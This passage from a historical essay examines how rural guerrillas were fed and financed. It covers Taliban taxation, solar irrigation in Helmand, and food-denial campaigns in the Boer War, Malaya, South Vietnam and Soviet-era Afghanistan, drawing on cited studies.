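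Pakistan also served as a sanctuary, which Jalali and Grau call essential. The main resistance parties had their leaders there, and fighters trained there. The mujahideen had few doctors, and a seriously wounded man usually died unless he was taken to Pakistan, where he would probably live if he survived the journey. Villages could not easily have replaced the refuge, training and medical care that Pakistan provided.

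### What the Taliban taxed

The Taliban also fought among farmers. *A Taxing Narrative* (Mansfield, 2021) describes local commanders and soldiers living in rural communities that had sheltered them during the war. A fighter near home could eat with his family or neighbours, and estimates of Taliban revenue would include little of that food. But the Taliban also collected a great deal of money, mostly from goods that Afghan villages did not produce.

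David Mansfield, who has studied Afghan farming and opium for more than 25 years, bases his estimates of Taliban revenue on over 6,000 interviews with farming households, almost 800 with traders, hauliers and other informants, and satellite images of fields, mines and border crossings. *Taliban Taxation in Afghanistan* (Amiri and Jackson 2022) uses fieldwork mainly from Helmand, Ghazni and Kunduz to describe taxes on harvests, transport and aid projects, the last of which gave the Taliban income from their enemies' donors.

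The harvest tax was *ushr*, which literally means a tenth. The Taliban imposed it on opium and legal crops, and the rate varied from place to place. According to Mansfield, opium farmers in the south, where most of the crop grew, usually paid 225 grams of opium per jerib (a fifth of a hectare), or about 2.5 per cent of the yield. In Nangarhar, Badakhshan and Balkh they paid in cash, often little more than $20 after the harvest. Farmers understated the size of their land, reported crop failures or paid with their worst opium. Village mullahs also had a traditional claim to the tithe, and the Taliban had political reasons not to take it from them.

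On the roads, the Taliban charged by the truck or by weight. Mansfield's rates for the south-west include the following:

| Item taxed | Taliban tax | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Truck of food | $187.50 | 1.3–1.9% |
| Tanker of diesel | $562.50 | 1.9–3.5% |
| Truck of cigarettes | $1,625 | 1.2–1.6% |
| Talc, per tonne | $6.25 | 6–8% |
| Opium crop, per jerib | 225 grams | 1.7–2.5% |
| Heroin base, production and transport, per kilogram | $5.63 | 0.3–0.4% |

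Counting trucks is easier than following prices, and it makes the collectors easier to supervise. The rate on talc was high because the Taliban collected the tax in Peshawar. They ran part of their tax system in Pakistan, where they also found refuge.

Drivers often preferred Taliban checkpoints to the government's. In late 2020, there were 32 checkpoints between the Iranian border at Islam Qala and Kabul. Government forces ran 29 and demanded money at every one, according to Mansfield. The Taliban ran three, charged at one and gave a receipt valid at the other two. Ashley Jackson, writing for the ICTD, a tax research centre, describes the Taliban's printed price lists and complaints procedure. One driver told her team that he had "to pay a bribe to pay tax to the Afghan government".

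Jackson had earlier studied Taliban rule for ODI, a British think tank, using 162 interviews with members of the Taliban, officials, aid workers and civilians. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted her as saying that the Taliban could easily extort more but tried "to look and behave like a state". Isar, a former chief of staff of the Afghan central bank, also argues in *The border business* that checkpoint taxes were important to financing the insurgency.

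### Why estimates of Taliban revenue disagree

The UN Security Council's Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated the Taliban's income in 2020 at $300 million to $1.5 billion a year. Even the lower figure is higher than Mansfield's estimate, and the gap is widest for drug income.

| Source and date | What it covers | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| UN Monitoring Team, 2020 | All income | $300 million–1.5 billion |
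| UN Monitoring Team, 2019 | Drugs | $400 million |
| US forces in Afghanistan, 2017 | Opium | At least $200 million |
| UN drugs office (UNODC), for 2019 | Making and trafficking opiates | $61–113 million |
| ICTD | Opium | About $40 million |
| Mansfield, for 2020 | Opiates | $19 million |
| Mansfield, for 2020 | All drugs | $27.5–35 million |
| Mansfield, for about 2019–20 | Drugs, minerals and cross-border trade | Up to about $240 million |

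Much of the disagreement about drugs comes from the word *ushr*. For years UNODC asked village headmen whether they paid it, assumed a rate of 10 per cent, and applied that rate to the whole drug trade. The Monitoring Team repeated such figures and added claims from the Afghan government, which was fighting the Taliban.

A 10 per cent Taliban tax on heroin is hard to believe. Heroin base sold for $1,500 to $1,750 a kilogram in the south-west, so the tax would have been at least $150. Mansfield had earlier estimated the producer's profit at about $45 a kilogram. Producers would have lost money on every kilogram and soon stopped production, ending the Taliban's revenue from the tax.

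In *The Taliban at War* (2019), sources inside the movement told Antonio Giustozzi, a historian of the Taliban, that it took in $225 million in drug revenue from Helmand in 2014–15 and another $60 million from Kandahar. Mansfield's figures for Helmand in 2020 add up to only about $10 million. Opium prices had fallen by then, but not nearly enough to explain a twentyfold difference. Taliban officials may have exaggerated their income, or Giustozzi's sources may have counted profits from members' own businesses, which Mansfield leaves out.

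Mansfield is the most convincing on drugs because he gives his rates and quantities, so anyone can check his sums. His total is less certain. About $110 million of it comes from detailed work on roads from Iran and Pakistan. He assumes another $72 million from trade with Central Asia, based on the value of that trade and reports of Taliban checkpoints. The total excludes foreign donations, kidnapping, extortion and harvest taxes on legal crops. The Taliban's full income was probably above $240 million, perhaps far above it if foreign donors were generous, but drugs were a much smaller part of it than the UN team claimed.

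Food would have been a small expense in any case. Feeding 60,000 full-time fighters at a dollar a day each would have cost $22 million a year, less than a tenth of the taxes that Mansfield counts. The remaining tax money could pay for things that villages could not grow.

### How self-sufficient the countryside was

Fuel is the clearest exception to rural self-sufficiency. Mansfield estimates that as much as 2.5 million tonnes entered Afghanistan from Iran in 2019, while official statistics recorded 1 million. Some of it crossed the desert border in 20-litre containers on tractors, then travelled by pickup to Ziranj, a town in Nimroz province, where traders loaded it into tankers. About four fifths of the Taliban's revenue in Nimroz came from fuel and other legal goods on the main highway. Drugs brought in about a tenth, even though the province was a centre of drug production and smuggling.

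Food also came in by truck. The Taliban charged food trucks a lower rate, which suggests that they understood how much people needed the food. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, later reported that incoming freight at Torkham, the main crossing from Pakistan, was mostly food, including flour from the World Food Programme.

The need for imported wheat depended heavily on the rains. After three years of drought, cereal production in 2001 was almost 40 per cent below its 1999 level and half its pre-war level, according to IDEAs, a network of development economists. Herds had shrunk by about 60 per cent since 1998. Even if pre-war farms had grown exactly enough for everyone, the 2001 harvest would have fed only half as many people. In the endurance formula, *p* was well below *c* for the country as a whole.

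Production recovered strongly in 2002. IDEAs credits better rain and a larger supply of seed, fertilizer and other inputs, so it is unclear how much of the recovery rain alone would have produced. The south, where the Taliban were later strongest, did not recover at the same time. FAO found that farmers in some southern areas sowed after the first rains and lost the crop when the rain stopped.

Opium made some villages more dependent on trade. Freethink's *Afghan farmers use solar panels to grow food — and opium* reports that poppies can earn a farmer three times as much as other crops. But a household that gives most of its land to poppy cannot eat the crop, so it has to sell the opium outside the village and buy much of its flour. Many of the Taliban's supporters were therefore commercial farmers with a foreign market, though unlike most city dwellers they had fields and knew how to grow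 wheat.

Qantara's *Taliban tax collectors help tighten insurgents' grip in Afghanistan* reports that the Taliban also collected electricity and mobile phone bills in return for leaving pylons and masts alone. The national electricity company estimated that it lost only about $66,500 a year to this. The Taliban could make people pay without controlling the grid because they were able to wreck the lines. The company went on running the grid and said it had a duty to serve the whole country.

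The Taliban also collected money in cities. A shopkeeper who lived in a Taliban district outside Kunduz paid them for each box of goods in his shop, although the shop was in the city, which the government controlled.

The Afghan countryside could feed its fighters in most years, but it was also part of a regional economy. The fighters and the government both took money from trucks on the same roads, so both had an interest in keeping the trucks moving.

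### Solar wells

Farmers in the south-western deserts depended on fuel to pump water from deep underground. *On the frontiers of development* (Mansfield, 2019) describes how deep wells, diesel pumps and a good opium price helped turn dry, rocky land into fields. Between 2002 and 2018, people brought about 3,600 square kilometres of desert into cultivation, according to an article from *The Economist* reproduced in UNGASS on Drugs' *Making the desert bloom*. But diesel was expensive and often of poor quality, and it regularly broke the pumps.

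Farmers began replacing diesel with solar panels in 2013. Green Prophet's *Solar panels driving opium trade in Afghanistan* (2022) cites a count by Mansfield of at least 67,000 solar-powered reservoirs. BBC News' *What the heroin industry can teach us about solar power* describes a Helmand farmer whose two arrays of 18 panels run two electric pumps. The pumps fill a large reservoir, and a small canal carries the water to his fields. He harvested opium in May and then grew tomatoes.

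The reservoir stores water pumped while the sun shines, so the farmer can irrigate at any time without a battery. Daily operation requires no grid, fuel deliveries or payment network. A diesel pump stops when the fuel runs out, so anyone who controls the tankers can reduce the harvest by withholding fuel. To stop solar pumps, an enemy would have to destroy the panels farm by farm, or block imports and wait for the equipment to fail.

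Waiting for the solar pumping systems to fail could take a long time. Panels commonly work for more than twenty years, though pumps and their electronics tend to wear out sooner. The region has tens of thousands of systems, so farmers could also keep some running with parts from others.

With their wells, the desert settlers of the south-west could probably have come close to feeding themselves. *When the Water Runs Dry* (Mansfield 2020) puts their population at 1.5 million. If all 3,600 square kilometres (360,000 hectares) of new farmland were under wheat and yielded only one tonne per hectare, the harvest would feed 1.8 million people at 200 kilograms per person per year. Not all the land is in use every year and some of it may still depend on diesel, so the settlers would not necessarily have had a surplus, but irrigated wheat can yield well over a tonne per hectare.

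Groundwater is the more serious limit. Mansfield's 2020 report says that the number of solar pumps was doubling each year, that this was unsustainable, and that the settlers recognized the danger. *Revolutions in the Afghan Desert*, a 2017 LSE exhibition, had already described a rapidly falling water table. By the time Mansfield wrote *High and Dry*, lower yields and falling opium prices had made life very difficult, especially in Bakwa district. Once a farmer has bought solar panels, the power is free, so he has little reason to pump less. A blockade might have made the wells last longer by keeping out new pumps.

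The panels, pumps and well-drilling equipment were imported. According to the LSE exhibition, there were also herbicides from China and Iran, and none of this development would have happened without opium. Farmers used income from an export crop to buy machinery that would keep working if exports stopped. They wanted to save money on diesel, but the machinery also made them much harder to cut off from supplies they needed.

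### What would have continued without outside trade

If all trade and aid across Afghanistan's borders had stopped in the mid-1980s while the Soviet army kept its own supplies, mujahideen in intact villages could still have eaten from their own harvests. They could have carried out ambushes with old rifles and whatever they captured or bought from Afghan soldiers. Groups in emptied areas would have had to leave once their flour ran out, probably within weeks or a few months. Ammunition for heavy weapons would have run out before rifle ammunition. At the usual rate of fire, mortar rounds and rockets would have lasted perhaps a few months, or longer if commanders chose to fight less.

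If the same thing had happened to the Taliban in 2019, they would have lost nearly all of the $240 million a year that Mansfield counts. Most of it came from taxing imports, and the revenue from opiates and minerals also depended on foreign buyers. The Taliban could still have taxed food crops at harvest, and fighters could still have eaten at home. Pickups and motorcycles would have stopped as fuel ran out, perhaps over weeks or months, because many people had fuel to hide. Mobile phones would have worked as long as the masts had power and someone repaired them.

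The first year would have been the hardest for food. A farmer who had sown poppy would have had to live on stored grain, livestock and help from relatives until the next wheat harvest, up to a year away. Afghans in the cities would have gone hungry sooner. In a drought as bad as that of 1999–2001, many villages would have starved too, and armed men who took the first share of the food would have been less welcome.

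When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, foreign aid "vanished overnight", according to *Taxing the Afghan Nation*, a study of Taliban taxation after the takeover. A year later, Jackson's article for the ICTD cited warnings that 95 per cent of Afghans did not have enough to eat. The Taliban stayed in power, but this was only a partial test of self-sufficiency. Their borders were open, humanitarian food still arrived, and customs duties supplied about 60 per cent of their revenue, according to World Bank figures in *Dawn*. A complete end to trade would have been considerably worse.

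With normal rainfall, part-time fighters in farming villages could probably have kept fighting for many years, since each harvest would have replenished their food. They could have killed officials, mined roads and kept outsiders from governing their valleys. Moving thousands of men across the country and taking its cities, as the Taliban did in the summer of 2021, would have been much harder.

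## Campaigns to starve rural guerrillas

Armies tried to cut off rural guerrillas' food in the Boer War and in the wars in Malaya, South Vietnam and Afghanistan. The guerrillas lost the first two wars and were on the winning side in the other two, so living among farmers was not enough protection by itself.

### Farm burning and camps in the Boer War

By June 1900 the British army had taken the capitals of the two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, in what is now South Africa. The Boers, farmers descended mainly from Dutch settlers, kept fighting in mounted bands called commandos, which got food, horses and information from the farms. To cut off this support, British soldiers burned about 30,000 farmhouses, destroyed crops, and killed or drove off millions of sheep and cattle.

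The British moved the inhabitants into camps. At the peak, these held roughly 115,000 Boers and, in separate camps, about as many black Africans. They also built about 8,000 small forts joined by barbed wire, which divided the country into areas that mounted columns could sweep.

An official count after the war found that almost 28,000 Boers had died in the camps, about 22,000 of them children under sixteen. Measles, typhoid and dysentery spread quickly among the crowded and badly fed people. The surviving records list more than 14,000 deaths among black Africans in the camps, and historians generally think the true number was 20,000 or more.

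The effect on the commandos is harder to judge. About 20,000 men were still in the field in May 1902, when their delegates met at Vereeniging to discuss peace. Some delegates said that their districts could hold out for months, while others had almost no maize left. The delegates accepted the British terms by 54 votes to 6. Their reasons included the devastation of the land, the deaths in the camps, attacks by armed Africans and the lack of any real prospect of winning. Hunger clearly influenced the decision, and the Boers had no foreign supplier to replace what the farms had lost, but the delegates might have accepted the terms even if they had had somewhat more maize.

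The camps may have helped the commandos by feeding their families. In December 1901 Lord Kitchener, the British commander, told his columns to stop bringing in women and children, which left the commandos to look after their families on burnt land. The camps had earlier given smaller rations to families whose men were still fighting, an early case of selective denial that the authorities gave up during 1901.

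### Resettlement and food control in Malaya

Malaya is the usual example of successful food denial. Communist guerrillas, most of them ethnic Chinese, fought the British colonial government from 1948 and the independent government from 1957, in a conflict known as the Emergency that officially ended in 1960. The guerrillas got much of their food from about half a million Chinese "squatters", few of whom had legal title to their land. The squatters had started farming along the edge of the jungle during and after the Second World War, when jobs and food were scarce.

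A secret organization called the Min Yuen collected food, money and information for the guerrillas. Some people gave willingly, but BiblioAsia, the magazine of Singapore's National Library, describes communists intimidating, torturing and murdering civilians to get supplies.

In 1950 Sir Harold Briggs, the general in charge of operations, began forcibly moving the squatters into guarded settlements, later called new villages. Stubbs, in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, cites a count of 385,000 people moved by the end of 1951 and a final total of 573,000 in 480 villages.

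The RAND study *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (Sunderland, 1964) argues that the government had to separate the guerrillas from the people and stop supplies and intelligence passing between them. Officials rationed rice tightly, which left households little to spare, and limited what shops could stock. Shopkeepers had to explain any mismatch between their stock and their recorded sales, and they punctured tins when they sold them so that the food would not keep. Guards searched workers at the village gates. In some areas the authorities sold rice only after cooking it, because it then spoiled within about a day in that climate.

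The government also used food as a punishment. In March 1952, after guerrillas killed twelve people in an ambush near Tanjong Malim, the new High Commissioner, Sir Gerald Templer, confined the town's inhabitants to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. He lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, after inviting households to name communist suppliers anonymously.

Several conditions favoured the government. The guerrillas received no material support from outside Malaya and Singapore. They had little following among the Malays, who made up about half the population, or among the Indians. The squatters were a fairly distinct group whom the government could move without uprooting the whole countryside. Malaya also imported a good deal of its rice, which passed through ports and warehouses before it reached the villages.

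### Why the guerrillas lost in Malaya

Hickey's US Army study, *Counterinsurgency Operations in Malaya, 1948-60*, credits central coordination and resettlement, and also rates food denial as highly effective. The historian Karl Hack puts the turning point between mid-1951 and mid-1952, after which the guerrillas never regained the initiative. He argues that resettlement had damaged their supplies and morale so badly that in October 1951 their leaders ordered less violence and more political work.

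The main difficulty with this explanation is timing, because hunger became a problem for the guerrillas only in 1952. According to Stubbs, many settlements in 1951 were barely fenced, and some of the home guards had batons instead of guns. At the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 villages that needed perimeter lighting had it. Food grown in and around the settlements was easy to take out. Of nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, none gave hunger as the reason. Over half said they disliked the party's policies, and over 40 per cent mentioned internal friction or hopelessness.

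Stubbs is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the 1989 book *Hearts and Minds in Guerrilla Warfare*. People who surrender are also an unusual sample of a guerrilla force. But if the guerrillas had been going hungry, at least a few of the 250 would probably have mentioned it.

Historians who doubt that resettlement was decisive offer three main alternatives:

- **Better government.** Templer, who arrived in February 1952, improved conditions in the villages, raised officials' morale and won some trust from the rural Chinese. Sunderland himself wrote a companion study, *Winning the Hearts and Minds of the People* (1964), which describes popular support as crucially important and credits public information and civic action with winning it.
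- **Communist mistakes.** The guerrillas slashed rubber trees, burned buses, confiscated identity cards and murdered villagers. Scholars who have worked on the party's own documents mostly think the resulting hostility led to the change of policy in October 1951.
- **Luck.** The Korean War began in the same month as Briggs's resettlement programme. Rubber prices quadrupled and tin prices doubled, which nearly doubled the government's revenue and helped pay for the villages.

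Statements by Chin Peng, the communist leader, support more than one side. He later described Britain's fenced new villages as a threat to the party's survival, but he also admitted that the party's military approach from 1948 to 1951 had been "utterly inappropriate". He had an obvious reason to blame the villages rather than his own decisions.

Food denial probably did more to wear down the guerrillas after 1952 than to turn the war in 1951. Guerrilla incidents fell from 450–500 a month up to December 1951 to around 100 a month by early 1953. Much of that drop came too early for hunger to explain it. But the number of guerrillas kept falling, from a little over 7,000 in 1951 to about 2,000 in 1957, by which time food control was much tighter.

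The resettled villagers lost their homes, their farms and much of their freedom. Stubbs cites research describing slum-like conditions, constant flooding, too few taps for drinking water and too little land for people who had lived by farming. There seems to be no good count of deaths caused by resettlement. The wider conflict killed about 6,700 guerrillas and caused nearly 4,700 civilian casualties, many of them inflicted by the guerrillas.

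### Strategic hamlets in South Vietnam

The South Vietnamese government tried something similar in 1962, with advice from Robert Thompson, a British official who had served in Malaya. By mid-1963 it claimed to have put more than eight million people in over 7,000 "strategic hamlets". The figure was greatly exaggerated. Many of these hamlets were existing villages with a ditch and a fence, which officials often made villagers build without pay.

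In the programme's first large operation, north of Saigon, about 70 of some 200 families agreed to move. Soldiers forced the rest to go and burned their houses. Few men of fighting age came with them, presumably because many had already joined the Viet Cong.

Elsewhere, the fences often enclosed guerrillas too. The village guerrillas described earlier farmed by day and fought at night, so officials could not separate them from other farmers without first identifying them. The Viet Cong also attacked hamlets or won them over from within. After President Ngo Dinh Diem was killed in a coup in November 1963, it became obvious that the government had exaggerated its control, and much of the programme collapsed. Villagers had lost homes, land and months of labour for little benefit. The number who died as a result is unknown.

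### Crop spraying in South Vietnam

American aircraft also sprayed crops with herbicide to keep food from the Viet Cong. Spraying forests to remove the enemy's cover was a separate, much larger effort that sometimes damaged crops too. Crop spraying began in 1962 and covered only 936 acres in its first two years. *An Evaluation of Chemical Crop Destruction in Vietnam* (Betts and Denton, 1967) gives totals of 14,050 acres for 1964, 67,430 for 1965 and 113,335 for 1966. One aircraft could destroy nearly all the vegetation on about 300 acres in a single flight.

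Betts and Denton worked for RAND, as did Anthony Russo, who analysed the same programme statistically. The two studies appeared in the same month and are not fully independent, because Betts and Denton use Russo's results as part of their evidence.

#### The interviews

Betts and Denton drew on 206 interviews, nearly all with former Viet Cong, though not everyone answered every question. Their evidence on rations comes from 61 former members of the regular forces, only about 15 of whom could describe the second half of 1966, when spraying was heaviest. The men reported rations ranging from barely to fully adequate, with no consistent decline. As many said their food had improved as said it had got worse.

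The exceptions were a few isolated platoons and companies in the Central Highlands, which had serious food problems. Betts and Denton thought crop destruction was the likely cause. Ordinary soldiers who were still being fed would not necessarily have known about other difficulties, such as officers diverting men from combat to find rice.

Many respondents described civilian families without enough food after spraying, and about 10 per cent knew of cases of starvation. Eighty-eight per cent said villagers blamed the Americans and the South Vietnamese government, and 74 per cent said the blame approached hatred. Only about 30 per cent said villagers blamed the Viet Cong.

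By comparison, 61 per cent said that villagers blamed the Viet Cong for American and government bombing and shelling. Villagers probably found it easier to understand why an army would shell a place where guerrillas were hiding than why it would poison their rice. Only sixteen respondents discussed whether spraying increased support for the Viet Cong, and half of them said it did.

More than half of the former Viet Cong were defectors, and almost all depended on the South Vietnamese government for their safety and livelihood. Their criticism of its programmes is more credible because they had good reason to be polite, although few had direct knowledge of opinion outside their own area.

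The government did little to reduce the anger. Respondents recalled only eight occasions when someone warned of spraying or explained it, and more than fifty when no one did. About 30 per cent mentioned aid from the Viet Cong after a spraying, often rice redistributed from families with a surplus. Government aid was rarer. Most villagers stayed on their land and hoped for a better harvest, so they remained, hungry and angry, in the same villages as the guerrillas.

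#### The statistical analysis

Russo (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of the U.S. Crop Spraying Program in South Vietnam*, compared the rice rations of 207 former Viet Cong from 16 regions. Regional averages ranged from 441 to 875 grams a day. If spraying had kept rice from the Viet Cong, men from heavily sprayed regions should have eaten less of it than men from similar regions that were sprayed less.

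Russo found no such difference, whether he measured spraying by the share of rice land destroyed in 1965 or 1966, by total acreage, or simply by whether aircraft had sprayed the region at all. Three other things predicted the ration well:

R = −370 + 1,300A − 846 log A + 752 log B − 0.75K

R is the daily ration in grams, A is the region's yearly rice production in tonnes per person, B is its production in tonnes per hectare, and K is the distance in kilometres from the centre of the region to Cambodia or Laos (for the northernmost province, to North Vietnam). The logarithms are to base 10. The Viet Cong ate more where farmers grew more rice, and 0.75 grams less a day for each kilometre from the border.

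Russo then used the equation to estimate how much spraying had reduced their rations. In Quang Tri, the northernmost province, aircraft destroyed about 23 per cent of the 1966 crop. Reducing A and B by 23 per cent lowers the predicted ration by 5 per cent, from about 660 grams to 627. He repeated this calculation for all ten regions with crop spraying that year.

| Ten sprayed regions, 1966 | Russo's estimate |
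|---|---|
| Rice destroyed | 56,000 tonnes |
| Rice the Viet Cong there needed for a year | 43,300 tonnes |
| Rice denied to the Viet Cong | 608 tonnes |
| People whose crops were sprayed | 325,000 |
| People affected per tonne denied | about 535 |

The aircraft destroyed enough rice to feed all the Viet Cong in these regions for about 16 months, but reduced what they ate by 1.4 per cent. For each tonne the Viet Cong went without, other people lost about 91 tonnes. The average loss was 470 grams per affected person per day, not much less than a guerrilla's ration.

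These numbers are less certain than they look. Russo tried many equations on only 16 regional averages and chose the one that fitted best, which partly explains why it accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation. Some of the averages came from as few as seven men. The 608 tonnes is an estimate from the equation, not an observed loss. Russo calls the number of people affected an "educated guess", based on average population densities.

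Comparing regions could also miss some of the effect, because the Viet Cong pooled much of their tax at province level and redistributed it, so spraying one area might have reduced rations slightly over a wider one. A simpler calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the Viet Cong lost the same share of their food as everyone else. Russo's figures imply that the ten regions grew about 1.5 million tonnes of rice and that spraying destroyed 3.7 per cent of it. At that rate, the Viet Cong would have lost about 1,600 tonnes, which is still 35 tonnes destroyed for each tonne denied. The program would be hard to defend whether the true ratio was 35 or 90.

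#### Who absorbed the loss

The Viet Cong took a small share of a large harvest and could increase that share. If spraying destroys a fraction D of the crop, a tax rate t has to rise to t/(1 − D) to bring in the same amount. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes and pays 10 in tax. After a loss of 23 per cent it has 77 tonnes. The tax collector can still take 10 tonnes by raising the rate from 10 to 13 per cent, which leaves the villagers with 67 tonnes instead of 90, so they bear the whole loss. Russo thought that the Viet Cong would be in serious trouble only if perhaps half or more of the rural economy were gone.

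The United States was also replacing the food it destroyed. Betts and Denton report that South Vietnam imported about 670,000 tonnes of rice in 1966, mostly American. They put losses at about 67,000 tonnes based on the area that crop-spraying flights covered, and at 90,000 to 100,000 tonnes after allowing for crops that survived and herbicide that spilled over from forest spraying. Their maximum was 150,000 tonnes. Imports may have saved many civilians from starving, but the Viet Cong could also buy or tax imported rice.

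The programme had some local successes, but they were too small to affect the Viet Cong's food supply as a whole. Its best defence is that it concentrated on thinly populated, food-scarce areas under Viet Cong control. Isolated units in the highlands had few villagers to pass the loss on to, and some did go hungry. Holliday and Gurfield found conflicting estimates of the effects of rice denial and thought the results probably depended on local conditions.

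Both RAND studies concluded that the programme might be counterproductive, and Russo recommended ending it. A confidential summary, *Effects of Crop Spraying in South Vietnam*, repeated these findings for officials, but American aircraft kept spraying crops until early 1971. Hundreds of thousands of people lost a harvest and some starved, though the exact number of deaths is unknown.

### Soviet attacks on the Afghan countryside

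In Afghanistan the Soviet army and its Afghan allies bombed villages, mined fields, burned crops and shot livestock. They also wrecked irrigation works, including the *karez*, underground channels that bring water from the hills by gravity. Some of this was reprisal, and some was meant to clear the ground around roads and bases, so it is unclear how far starvation was the purpose. In the Swedish Committee's farm survey, over half of the farmers still in the country reported that their villages were bombed in 1985, and about a quarter reported damage to irrigation. The committee worked mainly in areas held by the resistance, so these shares are probably too high for Afghanistan as a whole.

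The destruction drove away the farmers who had fed many of the fighters. Mujahideen in the emptied valleys then had to bring in flour on animals that could have carried ammunition, and to defend large supply bases. If their enemy had also been able to close the border with Pakistan, it might have forced them out of these valleys.

The Soviet army never closed the border with Pakistan before it left Afghanistan in 1989. Food, arms and money kept coming across, and several million refugees in Pakistan lived partly on foreign aid. The refugee camps freed fighters from having to feed their families, as the British camps in South Africa had, and also supplied the resistance with recruits.

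Estimates of Afghan deaths in the war range from several hundred thousand to almost two million, and they don't separate deaths from hunger, bombing and disease. By the end of the war, more than five million Afghans were living abroad. Of the four campaigns, this was probably the most destructive for civilians, and it did not defeat the guerrillas.

### How small a leak can feed a guerrilla force

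Malaya had about 80 resettled villagers for each guerrilla active in 1951. If villagers and guerrillas all ate 500 grams of rice a day, each villager needed to save only about six grams a day to feed the entire guerrilla force. In South Vietnam, Betts and Denton put the Viet Cong at 1.6 per cent of the population, so the same ration would have required about eight grams a day from each person. Vietnamese families who put aside a handful of rice at each meal gave more than that.

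No rationing system is accurate enough to detect six missing grams, because children eat different amounts, rice spoils, and people lie about how many live in the house. Rationing can expose a shopkeeper who sells sacks to the guerrillas, but a government can stop people from smuggling spoonfuls only by controlling what leaves the village. This explains the searches and the cooked rice in Malaya, and why so much food got out of the early settlements, which had a strand of wire and a few unarmed guards.

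A guarded fence also helps soldiers find guerrillas, who have to come to known places to collect food. Sunderland writes that hunger combined with military pressure weakened the guerrillas' will to fight.

Destroying food without separating guerrillas from civilians is far less efficient, because the fighters have first claim on the food and go short last. In practice, guerrillas would be in difficulty before the food ran out, since their neighbours would leave, hide food or fight back. But a great many civilians would have starved by then, and the survivors might reasonably blame whoever destroyed the crops.

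Separation is expensive and slow even when it works. According to Komer (1972), in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, defeating a few thousand poorly armed guerrillas took twelve years and cost just under $800 million, most of it from Malaya's tin and rubber revenues. He considered this remarkably cheap. The last guerrillas retreated into southern Thailand, and their party did not sign a peace agreement until 1989.

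## Supply, outside support and terrain in comparisons of many insurgencies

The guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan had farmers to feed them, foreign sponsors, borders to cross and plenty of places to hide. Because both had all of these advantages, we can't tell from these two countries alone which mattered most. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing dozens or hundreds of insurgencies. None of the best-known comparisons were designed to test whether guerrillas endure because they can feed themselves, but four of them provide relevant evidence.

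Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's RAND study *How Insurgencies End* (2010) examines 89 insurgencies. Another RAND study, *Paths to Victory: Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013), by Christopher Paul and three colleagues, examines 71. Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) examines why civil wars break out in some countries and not in others. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) examines why governments have become worse at defeating insurgents since the nineteenth century.

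| Study | Cases | Period | Outcome | Closest measure of supply or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connable and Libicki | 89 insurgencies | 1945–2006 | Who won, if anyone | Sponsors, sanctuary, urban share |
| Paul and colleagues | 71 insurgencies | Begun and ended since the Second World War | Whether the government won | "Tangible support" |
| Fearon and Laitin | 127 civil wars | 1945–99 | Whether a war began | Mountains, income |
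| Lyall and Wilson | 286 insurgencies | 1800–2005 | Government win, draw or loss | Mechanization of the army |

None of these measures covers food, but the studies can show how insurgents fared when they could rely only on their own countryside, and whether something else explains the success of rural guerrillas.

### Control of cities and countryside

Guerrillas may last longer in the countryside because governments find it harder to control, which has little to do with food. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that civilians mostly cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, since it can protect them, punish them and find out who has been helping its enemy. Cities are easier to control because many people live within reach of a few police stations. In the countryside, a government must either spread its forces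 thinly or leave most villages unguarded most of the time.

Suppose a government wants to guard 100,000 people who live in 200 villages of 500. Posting 20 soldiers in each village would take 4,000 men, and guerrillas could still gather 100 fighters and overrun any single post. If the same people lived in one town, 1,000 police could watch the main streets, and most of them could reach a fight within minutes.

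Matthew Kocher applied similar reasoning to whole countries in his dissertation, *Human Ecology and Civil War* (2004). He argued that a state whose people live in scattered rural settlements has more places it cannot police. Rich countries are mostly urban, so settlement patterns may explain some of the peace that other researchers attribute to wealth.

Paul Staniland's *Cities on Fire* (2010) deals with the exceptions, arguing that insurgents can persist in a city when they have strong roots in its social networks and the government has political reasons to hold back its security forces. Two cases that Connable and Libicki describe fit this fairly well. In the summer of 2004 American troops stayed out of the Iraqi city of Fallujah, partly because of negotiations, and al-Qaeda in Iraq used the respite to become the country's dominant insurgent group. The Americans retook the city that November.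 In Northern Ireland, Britain could hardly have used artillery on Belfast, and the Provisional IRA fought there and in the countryside for about 25 years before it and the British government recognized a stalemate.

More often, the police defeat urban guerrillas. Uruguay's Tupamaros, a left-wing group that began organizing in 1963, fought mainly in Montevideo, where half the country's people lived. They organized in cells of five to ten people to limit the damage from an arrest, and grouped the cells into columns that could obtain their own supplies. The security services still broke up the organization in a fairly short campaign and jailed most of its leaders.

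Connable and Libicki attribute defeats like this to informers, police intelligence and the lack of safe places to rest, and do not mention hunger. Urban guerrillas generally bought food in the same shops as everyone else, and governments kept the shops supplied because they wanted to continue governing the city. The failure of most urban insurgencies is therefore good evidence that cities are easy to police, but almost no evidence of what would happen if someone withheld the food. It supports Shulman's own answer to Patel, which was about surveillance, better than it supports the reply about infrastructure.

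How an army gets its food may affect how well it can control a population. According to Lyall and Wilson, states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century and became less and less likely to do so in the twentieth, mainly because their armies mechanized after the First World War. Older armies lived off the land, so soldiers had to deal with villagers and got to know who they were. A motorized army brings its food and fuel from the rear and learns much less about the people around it. If Lyall and Wilson are right, an occupier that needs nothing from the villages is hard to starve out but has more trouble finding the guerrillas. The main weakness of the argument is that armies mechanized in the same decades that nationalism spread and great powers began arming rebels around the world, so even data on 286 wars may not isolate the effect of mechanization.

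### Sponsors and sanctuary

Connable and Libicki started from Fearon and Laitin's list, dropped many of its conflicts and added some later ones. RAND analysts then answered questions about each war in two surveys in 2006. By their count, governments had won 28 of the wars, insurgents had won 26, 19 had ended with neither side getting all it wanted, and 16 were still going on. The table below covers only the 54 wars with a clear winner.

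| Insurgents' situation | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support that continued | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| State support that ended | 2 | 8 | 20% |
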